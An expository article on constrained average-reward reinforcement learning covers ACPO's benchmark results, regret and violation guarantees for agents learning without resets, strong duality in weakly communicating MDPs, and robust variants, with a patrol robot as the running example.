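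At each update, ACPO estimates how small changes in the network's parameters would affect the average reward and costs. It then picks the change that maximizes the predicted reward while keeping the predicted costs within their limits and changing the policy by at most δ. ACPO also uses Lagrange multipliers, but it calculates them from scratch at each update instead of letting them build up over many epochs.

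As a result, ACPO can settle on a randomized policy. Suppose the patrol robot always continues and leaves the dock with probability 0.3, so its dock frequency is 0.25. More patrolling earns more reward, and under a linear approximation the leave probability can rise to 0.38 before the frequency drops to 0.2. If δ permits this step, the true frequency is then 0.208, and the next update raises the leave probability to 0.399. The updates approach 0.4 without violating the 0.2 floor, and at 0.4 no permitted change improves the reward.

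If no permitted change satisfies the predicted limits, ACPO takes a recovery step. This combines CPO's recovery step, which only lowers the cost, with a step that lowers the reward, on the assumption that less reward also means less cost. That assumption holds in the test tasks but may not hold elsewhere. Agnihotri and colleagues found that putting 75% or 100% of the weight on the cost worked best. A final search shortens the step until the estimated costs are acceptable.

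In the tests, a simulated point mass and a four-legged "ant" had to collect objects or run in a circle. There were also two traffic tasks, Grid and Bottleneck. The agents observed between 9 and 96 variables. Agnihotri and colleagues trained the discounted methods with γ = 0.999 and judged all methods by average reward and cost over 1,000-step trajectories, with five training runs each.

| Task | ACPO's gain in average reward over CPO | Over PCPO |
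|---|---|---|
| Point mass, collecting | 52.5% | 36.1% |
| Ant, collecting | 41.1% | 61.5% |

ACPO achieved these gains without more violations. Agnihotri and colleagues also added Lagrangian penalties to PPO, a standard discounted method, and to ATRPO, a trust-region method for long-run averages. On both ant tasks and both traffic tasks, these two methods had the lowest rewards and still broke the limits. Since ATRPO already optimizes long-run averages, its poor results suggest that performance depends on how a method handles constraints as well as on which criterion it optimizes. Agnihotri, whose December 2025 thesis gives the same results, describes weak compliance and oscillation as common problems of penalty methods.

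The comparison somewhat disadvantages those methods. A Lagrangian loop's guarantee applies to the average over all its policies, but the tests evaluate the current policy at each checkpoint, after removing its randomness. A penalty method that switched between two policies, like the patrol robot with a changing penalty, would fail at nearly every checkpoint even if its overall average met the bounds.

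ACPO doesn't always stay within the limit either. It kept the cost close to the limit in the collecting tasks but exceeded it more often in Grid and Bottleneck, which Agnihotri and colleagues attribute to the complex behaviour involved. An operator with a strict lower bound would have to train with a safety margin, then check the policy on a log much longer than 1,000 steps.

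## Guarantees for an agent that learns without resets

Tests such as those of ACPO evaluate policies at checkpoints, so they don't count what an agent loses while learning. A patrol robot that learns on the job misses some required visits to its dock, and it isn't returned to its starting point after a mistake. For some algorithms, researchers have proved upper bounds on the total reward such an agent can lose and the total number of required visits it can miss.

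### Regret and violation

Suppose the agent must spend at least a share l of its time in L. Let g be 1 − l for a step in L and −l for any other step, and let J* be the best long-run average reward of any stationary policy that meets the floor. Over a run of T steps,

Regret(T) = J* · T − (total reward),

Violation(T) = −(sum of g over all steps) = l · T − (number of steps in L).

For a ceiling u, the violation is the number of steps the agent spends in L minus u · T. If both totals grow more slowly than T, their averages per step shrink to zero or below. The totals describe the actual run, so a bound on them that holds with high probability protects an operator who has only one robot.

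If the patrol robot must dock at least 20% of the time, J* is 0.8. Every step is either a patrol step or a dock step, so the robot's regret is the negative of its violation. It can keep both small only by docking close to 20% of the time.

Violation is a signed sum, so time above the floor cancels time below it. Suppose the robot rests at the dock for the first 120,000 of a million steps and then follows continue/leave. It ends with a dock share of 0.2, no violation and no regret. But if each dock step provides enough power for four patrol steps, the battery runs out soon after the robot starts work, because it now patrols for ten steps per dock step. The long rest doesn't help, since a full battery can't take any more charge.

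*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls this problem "error cancellations". In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent can have zero regret and still be unsafe in every other episode. If a vehicle hits a wall, driving too cautiously in the next episode doesn't undo the crash. They therefore calculate the shortfall of each episode's policy and add up only the positive ones. For the robot that rests first, the same rule gives 880,000 · 0.109 ≈ 96,000 missed visits instead of zero.

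Müller and colleagues proved that this stricter total can grow more slowly than the number of episodes. Their algorithm adds an entropy bonus and a term that discourages large multipliers, which together stop the policy from oscillating. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) gives a bound that grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Both results rely on resets, which give each policy its own expected total. Counting positive shortfalls at each step instead would not work, because every patrol step would add 0.2 to the violation even under the best policy. The guarantees below for agents without resets all use the signed sum.

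### What the environment must allow

Without resets, a single irreversible exploratory step can reduce the agent's reward by a fixed amount at every later step. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022), regret guarantees therefore require an MDP that is at least weakly communicating, even without constraints.

Ergodic MDPs are easier because the agent keeps visiting every state whatever it does, so it collects data everywhere. For these, Chen and colleagues achieved regret of order √T and a violation that stays below a constant however long the run. Their algorithm uses a slightly stricter limit than the operator's. It also requires the mixing time and the lowest long-run frequency with which any policy visits any state. The patrol robot's MDP isn't ergodic, because a robot that always rests collects no data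 about patrolling.

In other MDPs the main obstacle is the span, the difference between the values of the best and worst states. If an estimated transition probability is wrong by 0.01, the resulting plan can be wrong by 0.01 times the span. Travel times between states limit the span only when there are no constraints, because a constraint may forbid the agent from making the trip. Chen and colleagues give two algorithms for weakly communicating MDPs. One cuts the run into short stretches and solves a linear program for each, with losses of order T^(2/3). The other adds limits on the spans, which reduces the losses to order √T but makes the program non-convex, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it.

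### Holes in the set of attainable frequencies

The solutions to the flow balance equations that sum to 1 form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. All of these solutions are attainable in a unichain MDP, but some may not be in a weakly communicating MDP.

Suppose the patrol robot with "hold" starts in P. One policy holds forever, so x(P, hold) = 1. Another returns and then rests forever, so x(D, rest) = 1. The average of these two tables has 0.5 in each of those entries, but no stationary policy produces it. Under a stationary policy, a robot that keeps spending time in both states must keep moving between them, and those moves take up some of its steps. The attainable set is therefore not convex.

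The holes can leave a problem without a best policy. In an example from Yu, Baek and Lee, an agent can stay in either of two states or move to the other. It earns 1 each time it stays in the second state, but it must spend at least half of all steps staying in the first. If it leaves the first state with probability ε and the second with probability ε/(1 − 2ε), it spends exactly half of all steps staying in the first and earns 1/2 − ε/(1 − ε) per step. This is 0.490 for ε = 0.01 and 0.499 for ε = 0.001, but no stationary policy that meets the requirement earns 0.5.

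### Strong duality

Penalty methods rely on strong duality, which means that the best reward under the bound equals the maximum of the Lagrangian, minimized over all multipliers λ. This is a standard theorem for a linear program over a polytope. In May 2026 Yu, Baek and Lee proved that strong duality also holds for stationary policies in weakly communicating MDPs, despite the holes.

1. Every interior point of the polytope is attainable. An interior point gives a positive frequency to every state-action pair that can have one. The policy x(s, a)/x(s) then uses all these actions, so it has a single recurrent class and its frequencies match x.
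2. Every corner is attainable. A corner describes the recurrent class of some deterministic policy, and in a weakly communicating MDP the agent can reach that class from any start.
3. The holes don't change the best reward under the bound. If the best point of the polytope is missing, mix it with a small share of an interior point that exceeds the floor. The mixture is an interior point, meets the floor and earns almost the same. (If no interior point exceeds the floor, the compliant points form a side of the polytope, and the best reward on that side occurs at a corner.)
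4. The holes don't change the highest Lagrangian either. For a fixed λ it is linear in the frequencies, so it reaches its maximum at a corner.

Both quantities are therefore the same as for the full polytope, where they are equal.

The argument fails if the MDP is not weakly communicating. In the building with two wings, the polytope has corners at which the robot spends all its time in the south wing, but only 10% of robots get there. Yu, Baek and Lee say it is unclear whether duality holds for multichain MDPs, and it can fail when there is a one-way door. Suppose an agent starts in s, earns 1 for each step there and must spend at least half its time in t, from which it can't return. A stationary policy either stays in s forever or ends up in t. Only a policy that ends up in t meets the floor, and its average reward is 0. The Lagrangian is 1 − 0.5λ for staying and 0.5λ for moving. The larger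 of these is smallest at λ = 1, where it is 0.5, so the two sides of the equality are 0 and 0.5.

Where duality holds, it limits the price of a bound. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some policy exceeds the floor by a margin γ. At the best multiplier λ*, the Lagrangian of that policy is at least λ*γ, and it can't exceed J*, which is at most 1. So λ* is at most 1/γ. For the patrol robot, resting forever gives a margin of 0.8, and λ* = 1 is indeed below 1.25. Duality also implies that an agent can earn much more than J* only by falling short of the floor:

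Regret(T) ≥ −λ* · Violation(T) − (a term of order √T).

### A counter in place of a multiplier

The September 2026 algorithm of Yu, Bae and Lee uses this inequality. It adds the running shortfall z to the state and the difference Φ(z) − Φ(z′) to each step's reward. Φ is a Huber potential whose slope never exceeds Λ, so the reward for a single step stays bounded however large z becomes.

For a run of T steps, the algorithm uses √T stretches of √T steps each, with W = √T and Λ = 2/γ. In a run of a million steps, the patrol robot has 1,000 stretches of 1,000 steps, W = 1,000 and Λ = 2.5. Each stretch goes as follows:

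1. The agent estimates the transition probabilities from all its earlier visits to each state-action pair, whatever z was at the time.
2. It plans backwards from the end of the stretch and adds a bonus of β/√N to the value of each action it has tried N times. Actions with few trials look better than they probably are, which makes the agent explore them.
3. For each z, it clips the values so that no state exceeds the lowest one by more than a limit 2C, where C doesn't grow with T.
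4. It follows the plan and updates z after each step. The next stretch starts from the current state and the current z.

With high probability, the estimates in step 2 are never below the true values of the best policy. Those true values differ by at most 2C between states, so clipping doesn't make the estimates too low. Without clipping, the estimates could differ between states by as much as the length of the stretch, and errors in the estimated probabilities would have a correspondingly larger effect.

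The proof shows that the loss in reshaped reward is of order √T. The terms added by reshaping cancel except for the last, so Regret(T) + Φ(z) is also of order √T, where z is the final shortfall. Since Φ is never negative, the regret is at most of order √T. To bound the violation, the proof uses the duality inequality, which implies that Φ(z) − λ*z is at most of order √T. Once z exceeds W, Φ rises at a rate of 2/γ, which is at least twice λ*, so z is also at most of order √T. For the patrol robot, an extra dock visit becomes worth a lost patrol step when z passes 400, which is 0.0004 of a million steps.

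The May paper's own algorithm also plans in stretches, but it includes the bound in its objective, weighted by a multiplier that it updates after each stretch. With stretches of H steps, one update can reflect a shortfall of up to H visits, and the best step size still leaves a loss of order √(HT). Planning in stretches adds a loss of order T/H, because each plan ignores what happens after its stretch ends. Shorter stretches reduce the first loss but increase the second, and the best choice, H = T^(1/3), makes both of order T^(2/3).

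In the September algorithm, the penalty for a missed visit still changes, because the slope of Φ depends on z. But the agent knows exactly how each action changes z, so it can account for the future penalty when it plans. This removes the first loss, and using stretches of √T steps reduces the second loss to √T.

### The rates compared

The table lists guarantees for runs without resets. Linear structure means that rewards, constraint values and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features, so the number of states can be large. The T^(3/4) result comes from a 2023 algorithm by Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff that uses a multiplier but no clipping.

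| Algorithm | MDP | Regret | Violation | Violation per step at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, policy optimization | ergodic, finite | √T | constant | close to 0 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, multiplier | weakly communicating, linear | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| Chen and colleagues, linear programs | weakly communicating, finite | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | 0.01 |
| Yu, Baek and Lee, multiplier and clipping | weakly communicating, linear | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | 0.01 |
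| Yu, Bae and Lee, counter | weakly communicating, finite | √T | √T | 0.001 |

No algorithm can improve on √T for both totals at once, apart from logarithmic factors. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, which matter a great deal. For the patrol robot, the September theorem multiplies √T by about 18 to account for the spans and the numbers of states and actions, which raises the violation per step from 0.001 to 0.018, still without logarithms.

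The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the polynomial is large. For a million steps, the standard grid for z has four billion values, and planning for the two-state robot takes about 3 · 10¹⁶ operations, or more than a month at ten billion operations a second. But the robot's shortfall is always a multiple of 0.2, so five million values are enough, and with those, planning takes about an hour.

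Yu, Bae and Lee tested the algorithm over 32,000 steps in an environment with eight states and two actions. Its regret and violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps. The linear programs of Chen and colleagues earned more than J*, but their violation grew in proportion to time because they allow a fixed shortfall in every stretch, and a stretch lasts only seven steps at this run length. The programs' T^(2/3) guarantee still holds, since stretches are longer when the planned run is longer.

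The test doesn't quite match the theorem, which requires an exploration bonus at least about six times larger than the one tested. Yu, Bae and Lee report slower-than-linear growth only for bonuses up to the size they used. With the larger bonus, the agent may still be exploring at step 32,000.

### What the operator must know in advance

The September guarantee rests on several conditions besides a finite, weakly communicating MDP:

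- Some policy exceeds the floor by a margin γ, and the operator knows γ.
- An optimal stationary policy exists, with the same long-run averages from every starting state.
- The operator knows the spans of that policy for reward and constraint, and the length of the run.
- The reward and g are known, so the agent only has to learn the transition probabilities.

The last condition poses no problem for a steady-state bound, because the operator chose the set L. The margin is more restrictive. An exact target such as [0.2, 0.2] has no margin, and the interval [0.19, 0.21] has a margin of at most 0.01, which would raise Λ to 200. The spans are hard to know without the transition probabilities, which the agent is supposed to learn. Yu, Bae and Lee computed the margin and the spans from the true model in their test.

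The counter also gives no advantage in MDPs with linear structure, because the agent has to fit separate estimates for many values of z. This forces a coarser grid, which brings the losses back to T^(2/3).

Both 2026 papers cover only a single bound, but keeping the visit frequency within an interval requires two bounds when both ends are active. The duality proof extends to several bounds if one policy satisfies all of them with a margin, because the same mixing step works. The algorithm is harder to extend because the grid sizes multiply when each set has its own counter. Two counters with five million values each would have 25 trillion combinations.

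### When the model is wrong

When a robot learns in a simulator, the real transition probabilities may differ from the simulated ones. Robust methods look for a policy that does well under every model within some distance of the simulator's. The patrol robot that leaves the dock with probability 0.36, to guard against rarer alarms, docks least when alarms are rarest but earns the least reward when they are most frequent, so the worst model for the floor is different from the worst model for the reward.

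For this reason the worst-case frequencies need not form a convex set, and strong duality can fail even in ergodic MDPs. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses no multipliers. At each update, its algorithm compares the worst-case violation of every bound with a scaled-down version of the main cost, then reduces whichever is largest. To get within ε of the best cost and exceed no bound by more than ε, it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples if some optimal policy satisfies the bounds by a known margin, and 1/ε⁶ otherwise. For ε = 0.01 that is 10⁸ or 10¹² samples, ignoring constant factors.

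These samples come from a simulator that lets the learner try any action in any state, so the result doesn't cover learning in a single run. Satheesh and colleagues also assume that every policy is ergodic under every model in the set, which excludes the patrol robot. Without constraints, weaker assumptions suffice. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives finite-sample guarantees for weakly communicating problems by solving a discounted problem whose discount factor rises with the number of samples. The method in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also learns from a simulator. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the planning theory to multichain problems but doesn't cover learning from samples.
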